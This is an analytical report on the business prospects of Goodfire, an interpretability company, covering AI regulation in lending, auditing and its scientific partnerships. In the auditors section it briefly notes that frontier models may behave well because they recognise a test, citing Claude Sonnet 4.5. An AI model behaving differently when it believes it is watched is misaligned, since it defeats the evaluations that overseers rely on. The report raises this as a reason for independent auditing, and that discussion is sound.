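Goodfire launched Silico, its current platform, on April 30, 2026, for companies that train or fine-tune models. Silico includes a shared workspace and an AI agent that Goodfire calls a "model neuroscientist". If an engineer asks why a model fails on a certain kind of input, for example, the agent plans and runs experiments on the model's activations and reports the results. Silico also offers a "health check" for problems such as undertraining, and it can look for predictions based on spurious correlations, such as when a medical model recognises the hospital's scanner instead of the disease.

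The nonprofit institute Ai2 has described how Goodfire's researchers used its tools for *preference training*, which teaches a language model from pairs of better and worse answers. They predicted how the training would change the model's behaviour, traced unwanted changes to individual examples in the data, and tested repairs that kept the general improvement. This would be useful to an engineer with a large, messy set of training data. But Goodfire was using models, data and training methods that Ai2 publishes for anyone to use, so Ai2 was not obviously a customer.

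Customers still have to request access to Silico and cannot simply buy it with a credit card. In September 2026 Goodfire's website had a pricing page, a button for requesting a demonstration, and separate versions of Silico for language models, life sciences, and robotics and vision. By November the menu listed only language models and life sciences, the link to prices was gone, and visitors could "talk to our team". Goodfire appears to be negotiating each contract, and it may still serve robotics companies.

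How much a customer should pay depends on what its training mistakes cost. A company that spends $20 million a year on training would break even on a $1 million contract if Silico cut that spending by 5 per cent, which it could do by preventing one wasted run in twenty. Most companies that adapt an open model spend far less. When a $20,000 fine-tuning run goes wrong, the cheapest remedy is usually to change the data and run it again.

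## Whether regulated companies and auditors must look inside models

A bank that refuses someone a loan has to give reasons, even if they are hard to find. Contrary Research bases part of its case for Goodfire on duties like this. It argues that governments will want AI systems to be auditable and fair, and that Goodfire's tools could help them check. Regulation would create a market for those tools if it required something that cheaper methods can't supply.

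### Who has to explain what to whom

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. It distinguishes the *provider*, which develops a system, from the *deployer*, which uses it. If a software firm sells a bank a system for assessing loans, the firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer. American lenders have older duties, which apply whether or not they use AI.

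| Rule | Who owes it to whom | What they owe | Cheapest thing likely to satisfy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider to deployer | Instructions, accuracy figures, known risks, help with interpreting outputs | Documentation backed by test results |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider and deployer to the people at risk | Staff who can interpret, override and stop the system | Training, a clear display and a stop button |
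| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer to the person affected | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | A short written account, checked by changing the inputs |
| US adverse-action notices | Lender to applicant | The specific, principal reasons for a refusal | A scorecard, or a tested explanation based on the inputs |
| US model-risk guidance | Bank to its examiners, with no enforceable standard | Evidence that a model is sound and performs well | Benchmarks and comparison with real outcomes |

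The European Commission's *Article 13* comes closest to mentioning Goodfire's product when it lists a system's technical ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but providers have to describe that ability only "where applicable". The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, recommends explainability techniques for meeting the article, but a technique can help do so without reading the model's activations. Article 14 also mentions interpretation tools as an example of what human overseers might use.

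The European Commission's *Article 86* gives the refused applicant a right to have the bank explain "the main elements of the decision taken", but only if no other EU law already provides the same right. An essay published by AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, argues that this right may have little practical effect because the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, contains an equivalent one.

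The EU's Court of Justice interpreted the GDPR's right to an explanation in 2025, in a case about an Austrian customer refused a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check. The judges held that a complex formula would not be a proper explanation. They suggested that the company could instead say how much the result would have changed with different personal data. Anyone who can rerun the model with different data can find that out.

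The European duties have also been delayed. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* describes the amending law, which has been in force since July 27, 2026. The law postpones the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for uses that include assessing creditworthiness, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The deadline for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, is August 2, 2028. Lawmakers allowed the extra time because the technical standards weren't ready, so nobody can yet sell a tool that meets those standards.

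Article 86 may not have been postponed, since it is in a different chapter from the duties that were. It was originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. Lawyers could argue that the right it grants already exists, or that it can't exist until the rules defining a high-risk system apply.

A company that breaks the high-risk rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. This gives companies good reason to comply, and to choose methods that regulators already understand.

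### A refused loan

Suppose Daniel asks an American bank for $15,000 to replace his van. The bank gives an open-weight language model his income, his credit record, six months of bank statements and a letter about a period when he was out of work. The model returns a score of 0.38, and the bank normally lends at 0.50 or above. A loan officer reads the file, agrees with the model and turns him down.

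The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act now entitle Daniel to a notice. According to FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models* (2026), lenders must specifically and accurately explain the principal reasons for the refusal. "Our model gave you a low score" would not be enough, but the lender could cite "delinquent credit obligations" and "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" if those were the real reasons.

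The law doesn't require a lender to describe its model's reasoning. The official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, says a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. It adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. A lender that uses a scoring system can choose the reasons very simply, by finding the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just qualified.

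A language model has no list of scored factors, so the bank needs another method. Law360's *3 Ways to Limit Risks of Black Box AI in Financial Services* recounts that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces these laws against many lenders, warned in 2022 and 2023 that complex algorithms did not change the duty to send a proper notice. The duty comes from the statutes, so it doesn't depend on those warnings. When a person makes the decision, the reasons must also relate to what that person reviewed. An officer who weighed the file independently can supply the reasons herself, but if she mostly followed the score, the bank has to find out what lowered it.

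It can do this by editing Daniel's file and running the model again. Say that removing his missed payments raises the score to 0.57, raising his income to a typical level gives 0.46, and doing both gives 0.71. The effect of each change depends on whether the other has already been made, so a fair method averages the two orders:

missed payments: ½ × [(0.57 − 0.38) + (0.71 − 0.46)] = 0.22

income: ½ × [(0.46 − 0.38) + (0.71 − 0.57)] = 0.11

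These are *Shapley values*, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley. They add up to 0.33, the whole difference between 0.38 and 0.71, and they put missed payments first on the notice. With twenty factors there are over a million combinations, so software tries only a sample of them. A thousand reruns of a 5,000-token file, at $2 per million tokens, would cost the bank $10.

This method can go wrong if the bank deletes the missed payments but leaves in a letter apologising for them, because the model is then scoring a file that no real applicant would send. The model's answers may also vary from one run to the next. FinRegLab advises validating each explanation technique in the setting where the lender will use it, which here would mean checking that similar files produce similar reasons.

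The bank could avoid most of these problems by using the model only to copy Daniel's income and missed payments from his documents into a form. The bank would then use an ordinary scorecard to make the decision. An employee could check the form against the documents, and the reasons for the decision would follow exactly from the scorecard.

### What the model's features would add

Suppose the bank also runs a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the activations from which the model produces its score. The most active features are labeled "missed debt payment", "irregular income" and "foreign-born person". The bank learns little from the first two that it didn't already know from editing the file. The third could be very valuable, because the law forbids lenders from discriminating by national origin.

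Daniel's file doesn't state where he was born. The model might have inferred it from regular transfers to a relative abroad, and editing inputs would reveal this only if somebody at the bank thought to remove the transfers. Features are therefore more useful for detecting discrimination than for writing notices. But the bank has other ways to detect discrimination too, such as comparing refusal rates between groups or submitting pairs of files that differ only in the applicant's name.

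A feature can also be active without influencing the decision. To check, the engineers would have to switch off "foreign-born person" and see whether the score changes. If the score rises to 0.45, the feature affects it, but the label might still be wrong. The feature could instead respond to foreign bank transfers, which would raise different legal questions for the bank.

The bank can partly test whether such an explanation is *faithful*, meaning true to what the model computed. Removing the missed payments from the file raised Daniel's score by 0.19. If switching off the "missed debt payment" feature raises it by only 0.08, more than half the effect probably reaches the score in some other way. The SAE may have missed part of the information, or spread it over several features. Features from one layer also show only what the model represents at that point, not how it turned a bank statement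 into a score.

Using the model's own neurons, as Cammarata proposes, would remove the SAE's reconstruction error, but the neurons would still need to be labelled correctly. Contrary Research notes that there is no ground truth for which concepts a model uses, so nobody can check the labels against known answers. Eric Ho told Sequoia Capital in an interview that Goodfire hoped to eventually build a system that would let people ask a model why it gave a response "and get a faithful explanation". Daniel's bank can already ask the model for a reason, but a fluent answer is not evidence that the reason is the true one.

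Editing the file is therefore the better method for the notice. It directly measures what the bank has to report, which is how facts about Daniel affected the result. It also identifies things Daniel can do something about, such as a missed payment, whereas he can't do much about a feature inside the model, such as feature 31,402.

### What bank examiners look for

American bank regulators revised their guidance on model risk, the risk of losing money by relying on a faulty model, in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) suggests "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" as practical ways to check some models' design. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI, so an interpretability company could not fairly cite this suggestion to sell tools for those systems. It applies to conventional credit models, which are mostly far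 simpler than the networks Goodfire studies.

The guidance isn't enforceable either, and examiners won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. It also allows for vendors withholding a model's code, data or methods. A bank that rents a closed model is still expected to understand and monitor it, but a vendor such as OpenAI isn't expected to hand over the model's activations.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the same guidance in *Model Risk Management* (2026) and withdrew its 1997 bulletin on credit scoring. According to a blog post from FINOS, an open-source group for the finance industry, people had been using that bulletin in arguments about adverse-action notices and fair lending. So the general trend in 2026 was towards fewer written expectations.

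On November 4, the OCC (2026) published a separate framework on generative AI for its examiners, using the government's new name for AI, "Super Intelligence". The framework bears directly on Daniel's loan. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) explains that the framework ranks risks partly by whether a bank can trace an output to a rationale good enough for an adverse-action notice. AI-assisted underwriting, in which an officer decides, falls into the second-highest of four tiers. It would move into the highest if the bank removed the officer and let the model decide in real time.

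A bank with an opaque model in a high tier could buy interpretability tools, but the framework points mainly to other controls. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) lists red-team tests, LLM judges, audits and documentation among the evidence examiners may look for. The OCC recognises that conventional validation may not be enough for models whose answers vary, and its remedy is more testing. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against the framework.

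Examiners have asked similar questions in practice. In June they asked banks where they used AI in lending and whether they had "kill switches", according to CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. By October they also wanted to know whether banks could track and audit the decisions of AI agents, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). Banks could answer most of that with a complete log of what an agent read and did.

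The investors' best evidence is in Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). The OCC report named lack of explainability as a significant challenge and also said that banks might extend generative AI to "material financial decisions". If banks badly want to do this and can't satisfy themselves about the models, some will pay to look inside them. They would be paying so they could use a model they want, as in Amodei's argument about lost sales, rather than because a rule required it.

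### What regulated companies bought last time

From about 2018, investors funded several startups that sold regulated companies explanations of machine-learning models used for tasks such as scoring loans and detecting fraud. Their software mostly used Shapley values and similar methods, which attribute a model's result to its inputs.

TruEra is the closest precedent for Daniel's bank. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University helped found it in 2019, and Standard Chartered, an international bank, used its software to check lending models for bias. When language models became popular, TruEra turned to testing applications built on them and released a free tool for this, TruLens. Snowflake, a data-storage company, bought TruEra in 2024 for an undisclosed price.

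Fiddler, founded in 2018 by a former Facebook engineering manager, made explanations its main selling point. It later put more emphasis on monitoring, which warns a customer when a model's data or accuracy changes, and then on guardrails for language models. Its customers have included the US Navy, which used its software with models that detect underwater mines. At the end of 2024, Fiddler was still independent and still raising venture capital. Arthur, which monitored models for accuracy and bias, raised $42 million in 2022 and the next year launched a filter that sits between a company's software and a language model.

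All three moved from explaining models towards testing and monitoring them. One commercial reason is that a bank may need an explanation method once, when it approves a model, but needs monitoring every day. Free software also put pressure on the price of explanations. Contrary Research mentions InterpretML, which is free, as is SHAP, the standard package for calculating Shapley values.

Zest AI did better by selling lenders underwriting models that come with the reasons for each refusal, and it raised $200 million in 2024. Its customers hope to make more good loans, and the explanations let them do so legally. A company that sold only the explanations would get a much smaller part of the lender's budget.

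The largest sale in a neighbouring business was CoreWeave's purchase of Weights & Biases, the experiment-tracking company where B Capital's Yanda Erlich used to work. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, announced the deal in March 2025, reportedly for about $1.7 billion. Investors had valued Weights & Biases at $1.25 billion in 2023, the same valuation Goodfire received in its Series B, so those who bought at that price made a return of roughly a third.

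### The forecasts for "explainable AI"

Contrary Research puts the market for explainable AI at about $10 billion in 2025 and $25 billion by 2030, which implies growth of 20 per cent a year. It doesn't specify what the figures include. They can't refer mainly to tools for looking inside language models, because Menlo estimates that companies spent a total of $8.4 billion on language models in mid-2025, and they did not spend more on explaining the models than on using them.

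Forecasts of this kind usually combine software with consulting and other services, for uses ranging from fraud detection to predicting machine breakdowns. If a $1 million fraud-detection system gives a reason with each alert, a forecaster might count the full $1 million as spending on explainable AI, though the customer was paying to catch fraud.

With 1 per cent of a $10 billion market, TruEra, one of the earlier startups, would have had sales of $100 million a year, and nothing about its history suggests sales on that scale. An estimate built up from customers is smaller and more believable. If 100 large banks each paid $300,000 a year to examine their language models, the market would be worth $30 million a year.

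### Auditors and embedded evaluators

Auditors might buy interpretability tools even if the companies they audit don't, but that depends largely on what an audit has to include. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. An auditor can check whether a developer followed its own safety plan by reading documents, interviewing staff and inspecting test records, without examining the model's activations. California is to have a registry of AI auditors. A registry helps developers find an auditor, but being listed doesn't by itself give the auditor access to a model.

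The White House accord of September 2026 has the same limitation. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so an auditor who wanted a model's activations would have to persuade the company to share them.

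Auditors of frontier models have a stronger reason to want interpretability tools than Daniel's bank does. The bank can trust the results when it reruns its model on an edited file, because the model has no evident reason to treat the file as a test. A frontier model may behave well partly because it recognises a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 apparently did. An outside auditor who saw only good answers could not tell how much of the good behaviour would continue outside the test, even after running more tests of the same kind.

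The embedded evaluators could be the first outsiders able to check this routinely. Amodei proposed them in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and committed Anthropic to having them, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. They would be third parties working inside the company, which makes giving them access to the weights much less risky. But an evaluator could work at Anthropic and still see only what employees outside the interpretability team see. These commitments will create a market for tools only if the evaluators are allowed to run their own software on the activations.

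If evaluators are allowed to look inside models, they will need to decide whose software to use. The developer's own tools would be ready and free, but the evaluators would then be checking the developer with tools it had built. An outside supplier could solve that problem if it were independent of the developer. But Goodfire's researchers are to work inside OpenAI, and Anthropic has owned shares in Goodfire since 2025. Since 2002, American law has barred accounting firms from selling most consulting services to the public companies they audit, because a firm may go easy on a client that pays it for other work. A similar rule for AI would probably stop Goodfire from auditing OpenAI.

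Goodfire could still sell software to the auditors and leave the judgements to them, but it would make few sales because there are few frontier developers to audit. If the auditors of all six companies in the accord each spent $2 million a year on interpretability tools, the total would be $12 million a year.

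## Whether users of scientific models will pay for discoveries

Daniel's bank finds that its model gave him a low score because of a missed payment, a reason any loan officer could have suggested. Biologists who ask the same kind of question about a model trained on DNA might get an answer nobody has suggested before. One such discovery could be worth far more than a filter for phone numbers.

*Scientific models* are large models that researchers train on data such as DNA sequences or crystal structures rather than mainly on text. Some predict better than experts do. A model that beats every expert may have learned patterns that people have missed, and interpretability researchers could look for those patterns in its parameters and activations. In Goodfire's essay on optimism, Eric Ho imagines recovering new principles of biology from models trained on millions of DNA sequences.

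Interpretability also has less competition here than in a bank. Biologists can't get an explanation by prompting a DNA model, because its inputs and outputs are only DNA sequences. They can change a letter and see how the prediction changes, much as the bank edits Daniel's file. But the human genome has about three billion letters, so they need some idea of where to look.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

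The best early evidence comes from chess. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became stronger than any person by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero's activations for ideas that the best human players lacked. Tom McGrath, now Goodfire's chief scientist, was a co-author. The researchers acknowledged that a program can also beat people through calculation alone, in which case it would have no new ideas to teach them.

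AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring a tree of possible continuations. The researchers took a continuation it preferred and a worse one it had rejected, and recorded the activations at each step *t* of both, *z*⁺ₜ and *z*⁻ₜ. They then looked for a vector *v*, with as few non-zero entries as possible, that satisfied

*v*·*z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v*·*z*⁻ₜ at every step *t*

For example, if AlphaZero chose the first continuation because it gained space, *v* should be a direction that represents space. Reversing the inequality finds things that AlphaZero avoided.

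Most of the vectors were useless or familiar. To filter them, the researchers tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero, using positions that illustrated it, and this step eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts. They then dropped 27.1 per cent of the remainder because activations from AlphaZero's games didn't describe them consistently better than activations from human games, which left fewer than 2 per cent of the original concepts.

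Four grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and tried a new set of puzzles. The right answer was whatever AlphaZero would play. All four improved. The biggest gain was from 0 to 42 per cent and the smallest from 38 to 44 per cent, which was one extra puzzle. Together they went from about 13 right answers out of 52 to about 24.

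In one position a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to the square e3. AlphaZero moved it to g5 first, where a pawn would chase it back to e3. The detour drew the pawn forward and weakened the black king's position, which made a queen sacrifice work several moves later. The grandmaster called AlphaZero's move "clever". The grandmaster had solved none of the first four puzzles on this concept, then solved two of the next four.

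The experiment had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's play in random positions, so the four players may have improved because they got used to its style or had easier puzzles the second time. Ideas in chess are also unusually easy to check, because anyone can play out the position against a strong program, whereas biologists have to test theirs in a laboratory.

### Known biology in Evo 2

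Goodfire's most prominent scientific partner is the Arc Institute, which trained Evo 2 on more than 9 trillion letters of genetic sequence from every domain of life. In *Interpreting Evo 2*, published in February 2025, Goodfire's researchers describe training SAEs on several layers of the model. They focused on layer 26 of 32 in the 7-billion-parameter version because its features looked most interesting to biologists on first inspection. They had used earlier layers in language models, and they suspect that Evo 2 needs fewer layers to select the next token because DNA has only four letters.

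Some features in Evo 2 marked the stretches of DNA that code for proteins, or the boundaries between coding and non-coding parts of a gene. Others responded to sequences for RNA molecules that help build proteins, or to DNA that viruses had left behind. The most impressive ones tracked whether a stretch of DNA codes for a spiral or a flat sheet in the folded protein, so Evo 2 had learned something about protein shapes from DNA sequences alone.

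Contrary Research credits Goodfire with uncovering new knowledge about DNA through Evo 2, but Goodfire's announcement doesn't support that. The findings in it were already in biology textbooks, and Goodfire only hoped that its methods might reveal new mechanisms.

The way researchers label features makes it hard to find ones that represent undiscovered mechanisms. In an explanation of the method, Mukherjee notes that Goodfire's team began with known concepts and looked for matching features instead of taking each feature and guessing what it meant. Arc Institute's *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer* likewise shows features that correspond to known concepts in 100 bacterial genomes, ranked by how well they match. A feature for an undiscovered mechanism would match nothing and rank near the bottom, among meaningless features. Someone would have to guess which low-ranked features were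 worth an experiment.

Later work has the same limitation. *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* reports that SAE features were easier to interpret than Evo 2's raw activations in 42 of 55 tests. This is good evidence for the method, but the tests used existing annotations of the human genome. The tree of life that Goodfire recovered from the model was also already known. An outside group repeated the analysis in under five days and found the same pattern, but weaker, possibly because it had prepared the data differently.

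An SAE might still pay for itself if it let biologists design DNA by turning features up and down. This kind of steering would be more useful in Evo 2 than in a chatbot, because biologists can't tell Evo 2 in words what they want. Goodfire had only "early signs of life" from steering in 2025. Anyone can download the layer-26 SAE, published as *Evo 2 Layer 26 Mixed*, without becoming a customer.

### A possible blood test for Alzheimer's disease

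Goodfire's strongest claim to a new discovery comes from its work for Prima Mente, a neuroscience startup with its own laboratory. Dying cells release short fragments of DNA into the blood. Prima Mente trained Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model, on human DNA that included such fragments and their *methylation* (chemical tags that affect which genes a cell uses). The startup then used Pleiades to recognise Alzheimer's disease in blood samples from 81 people in Oxford, about half of whom had the disease. According to Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, Pleiades did about as well as the leading protein tests.

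Prima Mente didn't know which signals the model was using, so Goodfire's researchers joined its team to find out. Probes showed that the last layer of Pleiades contained accurate information about each fragment's methylation and length, but that didn't prove the classifier used it. The researchers then trained an SAE and estimated how much the diagnosis depended on each feature. They found that it depended mostly on nine features, all of which tracked fragment length. They had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier studies had linked it to Alzheimer's.

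They then tried to do without Pleiades. They calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate numbers per person. To find the reliable ones, they repeated the selection on 100 random resamplings of the Oxford data and kept the 11 numbers selected at least 90 times. They combined these into a score with a simple formula and tested the score on 25 people from a separate study. They built formulas the same way from methylation and from the types of cell the fragments came from.

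The results are in *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy person. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

| What the formula used | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The intervals are wide enough that a larger study could put methylation ahead of fragment length. The comparison with protein tests also used the full Pleiades classifier, not the simple formula. *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades*, Prima Mente's preprint, reports its best results from combining the model with protein markers. Pleiades may therefore be more useful as an addition to existing tests than as a replacement.

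Fragment length might also reflect something other than the disease. For instance, if a clinic leaves blood standing too long before processing it, blood cells break open and add their own DNA to the sample. Goodfire tried to reduce such effects by ranking each person's measurements against one another, but it acknowledges that researchers can't use interpretability to tell real biology from an artefact of data collection.

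No outside laboratory is known to have confirmed the result. The 25 people came from a different study, but Goodfire and Prima Mente did the analysis themselves. Goodfire says validation in larger groups is under way. GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reports that Prima Mente is running studies that follow the same people over time.

### Whether it was the first major finding

In its Series B announcement, Goodfire called the Alzheimer's result the "first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large model that people can adapt to many tasks). AlphaZero doesn't contradict this claim, since chess isn't a natural science.

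Work on protein models is a better challenge. In 2024, Elana Simon and James Zou's InterPLM used SAE features to suggest annotations missing from a protein database. IBM's *AI starts to explain itself in drug discovery labs* describes a later MIT study that also trained an SAE on a protein model and found that some features corresponded to known protein families and functions. Researchers had therefore already extracted biological information from such models, and the suggested annotations were small findings of a sort.

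The claim therefore depends on the word "major". A reliable new way to detect Alzheimer's from blood would be major, and applying fragment length systematically to the disease seems to have been new. But cancer researchers were already using fragment length to detect tumours, so a biologist could have tried it on Alzheimer's without examining the inside of a model. Goodfire's phrase for its contribution, "hypothesis triage", is more accurate. Its researchers found a promising hypothesis, and larger studies will show whether it holds.

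### More candidate materials

Goodfire's work with Radical AI, a materials startup, promised a more immediate benefit. The two companies wanted materials with a *band gap* (the energy needed to free an electron to carry current) of 4 to 6 electronvolts. They used MatterGen, a model that generates a candidate crystal by removing random noise step by step. Goodfire's *Using Self-Correcting Search to Accelerate Materials Discovery* explains how they trained a probe to predict the finished material's band gap from MatterGen's activations. At each step, they accepted the model's proposed change if it brought the predicted band gap closer to the target. If the change moved the prediction further away, they accepted it only some of the time, and less often for larger moves.

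A candidate counted as viable if it was stable, different from the others in the batch and absent from MatterGen's training data. Without the probe, only 6.5 per cent of candidates were viable and had the right band gap. The probe raised that share by 27 per cent in one account of the results and by about 30 per cent in another. With a 27 per cent increase, 1,000 attempts would produce about 83 good candidates instead of 65.

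All these assessments were computational. Stability was calculated from whether a material would tend to break down into simpler compounds, and the band gaps were approximations too. Goodfire doesn't report that anyone made the materials. According to *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026), Radical AI's robotic laboratory can make and test more than 25 alloys a day, but metal alloys have no band gap, so checking these candidates would be a different task.

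A customer could also get the extra candidates by running the ordinary method about 27 per cent longer. Goodfire's method saves about $270 for every 1,000 attempts if generating and screening a candidate costs $1, and about $270,000 if it costs $1,000. Accurate quantum calculations can take days or weeks, as Goodfire noted when it announced the partnership, but researchers often use much faster approximations. Either way, the customer is paying for efficiency, since researchers don't learn from the probe why a material has a particular band gap.

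### Genetic variants at the Mayo Clinic

Goodfire's collaboration with the Mayo Clinic has produced something closer to a usable product. When a child has symptoms of a rare genetic condition, doctors sequence the child's DNA and look up unusual variants in ClinVar, a public database. Often nobody knows whether a variant is harmful.

Goodfire's *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions* reports a probe that compares Evo 2's activations on the usual sequence and on the variant. On about 839,000 single-letter variants in ClinVar, its AUROC was 0.997, close to the maximum of 1. Goodfire says the probe also beat existing tools on several types of variant. But the overall score includes many easy comparisons, such as between a change that cuts a protein short and one that leaves it unaltered. Doctors most need help with the roughly 2 million variants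 of uncertain significance, for which there are no known answers to test against.

Other probes estimate which biological functions a variant disrupts, and a language model uses their readings to write an explanation. An LLM judge gave these explanations an average of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for explanations written without the probes. The explanations can include only mechanisms that biologists have already annotated, so this method helps doctors use existing knowledge but can't discover unknown mechanisms, though Goodfire suggests that SAEs might. The research was still undergoing peer review when Goodfire described it.

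A diagnostic laboratory might well pay for predictions this good, but Goodfire has put the results for all 4.2 million ClinVar variants online for free. It could still charge to analyse patients' variants that aren't in the database, if it and Mayo chose to, but a diagnostic company would first want evidence from real patients.

### Four ways to be paid

An interpretability company could charge for discoveries in several ways, which differ mainly in how long it waits and how much risk it takes.

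| Payment | When the money comes | Main risk to the seller | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service fee | During the project | Sales grow only as fast as the research staff | Goodfire's work for Prima Mente, at an undisclosed price |
| Software licence | Usually every year | The customer switches to free tools or builds its own | Pfizer's licence for Chai Discovery's models |
| Milestone payments | Some at signing, the rest over years | The drug or test fails before most payments are due | Boehringer Ingelheim's agreement with Variant Bio |
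| Ownership of a discovery | After someone sells a product based on it | The owner pays for years of trials and may get nothing | None known in interpretability |

Goodfire sold Prima Mente access to its platform and the work of its researchers, according to Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection*. This is probably a service fee, or a fee combined with a licence. It's the safest arrangement for Goodfire, but if Goodfire charged only a fee, it won't earn any more if the biomarker becomes a billion-dollar test.

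A licence would suit investors better, since sales wouldn't depend on hiring. Chai Discovery announced in 2026 that Pfizer would use its molecule-design models, along with a custom model based on Pfizer's own data. But Chai's software produces possible drugs, while Goodfire's examines models that a customer must already have. Goodwin's *Inside The AI Deals Rewiring Drug Discovery* (2026) describes a trend of drug companies bringing outside AI models in-house. This could help Goodfire if the companies also get the weights, because its tools can then read the models' activations.

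The largest headline figures come from milestone agreements. pharmaphorum's *AI in drug discovery and development* values a 2026 partnership between AstraZeneca and insitro, which uses machine learning to discover drugs, at $1.5 billion. Variant Bio, which looks for drug targets in genetic data, gets an initial payment from Boehringer and could earn more than $120 million in later licence and milestone payments, according to Income Magazine's *Variant Bio lansează o platformă de descoperire de medicamente*.

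Such totals are a poor guide to what an agreement is worth at signing. Suppose a seller gets $5 million immediately and another $120 million in eight years if a drug succeeds. If the chance of success is 10 per cent, the expected later payment is $12 million. An investor who wants a return of 15 per cent a year would value that payment at $12 million ÷ 1.15⁸, or about $3.9 million today, so the "$125 million deal" is worth roughly $9 million.

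Owning the discovery offers the most money but takes the longest to pay off, and a biomarker may be impossible to patent. In 2015 an American appeals court struck down a patent on a prenatal test that detected fetal DNA in the mother's blood, because the judges considered the DNA's presence there a natural phenomenon. A link between fragment length and Alzheimer's could be unpatentable for the same reason. A company might instead patent a particular laboratory technique or keep its formula secret, but Goodfire has already published its method in some detail.

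### From a biomarker to a test that earns money

Doctors won't order an Alzheimer's test just because it worked on 25 people. The confidence interval for fragment length is almost 0.4 wide and shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of people, so narrowing it to 0.1 would take about 400 people. Those people would also need to be more varied than volunteers from two small studies.

The developers then have to show that different laboratories get the same result from the same blood sample. To prove that the test catches the disease early, they must follow people who are still healthy or have mild symptoms to see who becomes ill. That can take years, however quickly a model found the signal. Regulators will want this evidence, and insurers will probably also want to know whether the result changes a patient's treatment.

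Turning a biomarker into a cleared blood test can take years. In July 2020, researchers reported that blood levels of a protein called p-tau217 could distinguish Alzheimer's from other conditions. Their study included 1,402 people, 56 times as many as Goodfire's test group. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared the first blood test for Alzheimer's, which measures p-tau217 and another protein, almost five years later, in May 2025. Any new test now has to compete with that one or improve on it.

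A service fee fits Goodfire's current evidence best because it avoids the wait. A customer like Prima Mente has thousands of possible biomarkers and can't test them all. If interpretability cut a shortlist from 20 biomarkers to 5 and each laboratory study cost $100,000, the customer would save $1.5 million, and a fee of several hundred thousand dollars would be reasonable. The customer would lose that saving if the biomarker it needed was among the 15 removed.

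### Partners that publish and customers that pay

Most of the public evidence for Goodfire's scientific work comes from partnerships with non-profits. The Arc Institute gives its models away and wants other scientists to use them, so it has good reason to publish what Goodfire finds in them. The work on Evo 2 appeared in *Nature*, which will impress future customers. But a drug company that found a new target with Goodfire's help would want to keep it from its rivals, and Goodfire might not be able to name the customer.

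A long list of non-profit partners doesn't show that anyone is paying much. Non-profits usually depend on grants and donations, and they can offer a startup things it needs more than a modest fee, such as an unusual model, medical data and experts who can recognise an interesting feature. Arc may have paid Goodfire, or each may have covered its own costs.

The Mayo Clinic's arrangement is even less like an ordinary sale. Goodfire disclosed in its announcement of the collaboration that Mayo has a financial interest in the technology and will spend any revenue it receives on its non-profit work. The interest could be shares, royalties or something else, but in any case Mayo stands to make money from the technology, so its participation is weaker evidence of demand than a purchase by a hospital with no financial stake.

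That disclosure is the closest any of these partnerships has come to making payment terms public. Goodfire has not published a price, a milestone or how ownership is divided for its work with Arc, Mayo, Prima Mente or Radical AI. Prima Mente and Radical AI are also startups, with limited money to spend. The AD Data Initiative, which funds Alzheimer's research, doubled its $1 million prize so that it could name Prima Mente and another team joint winners. A $1 million contract would be good for Goodfire but would use up a prize of that size.

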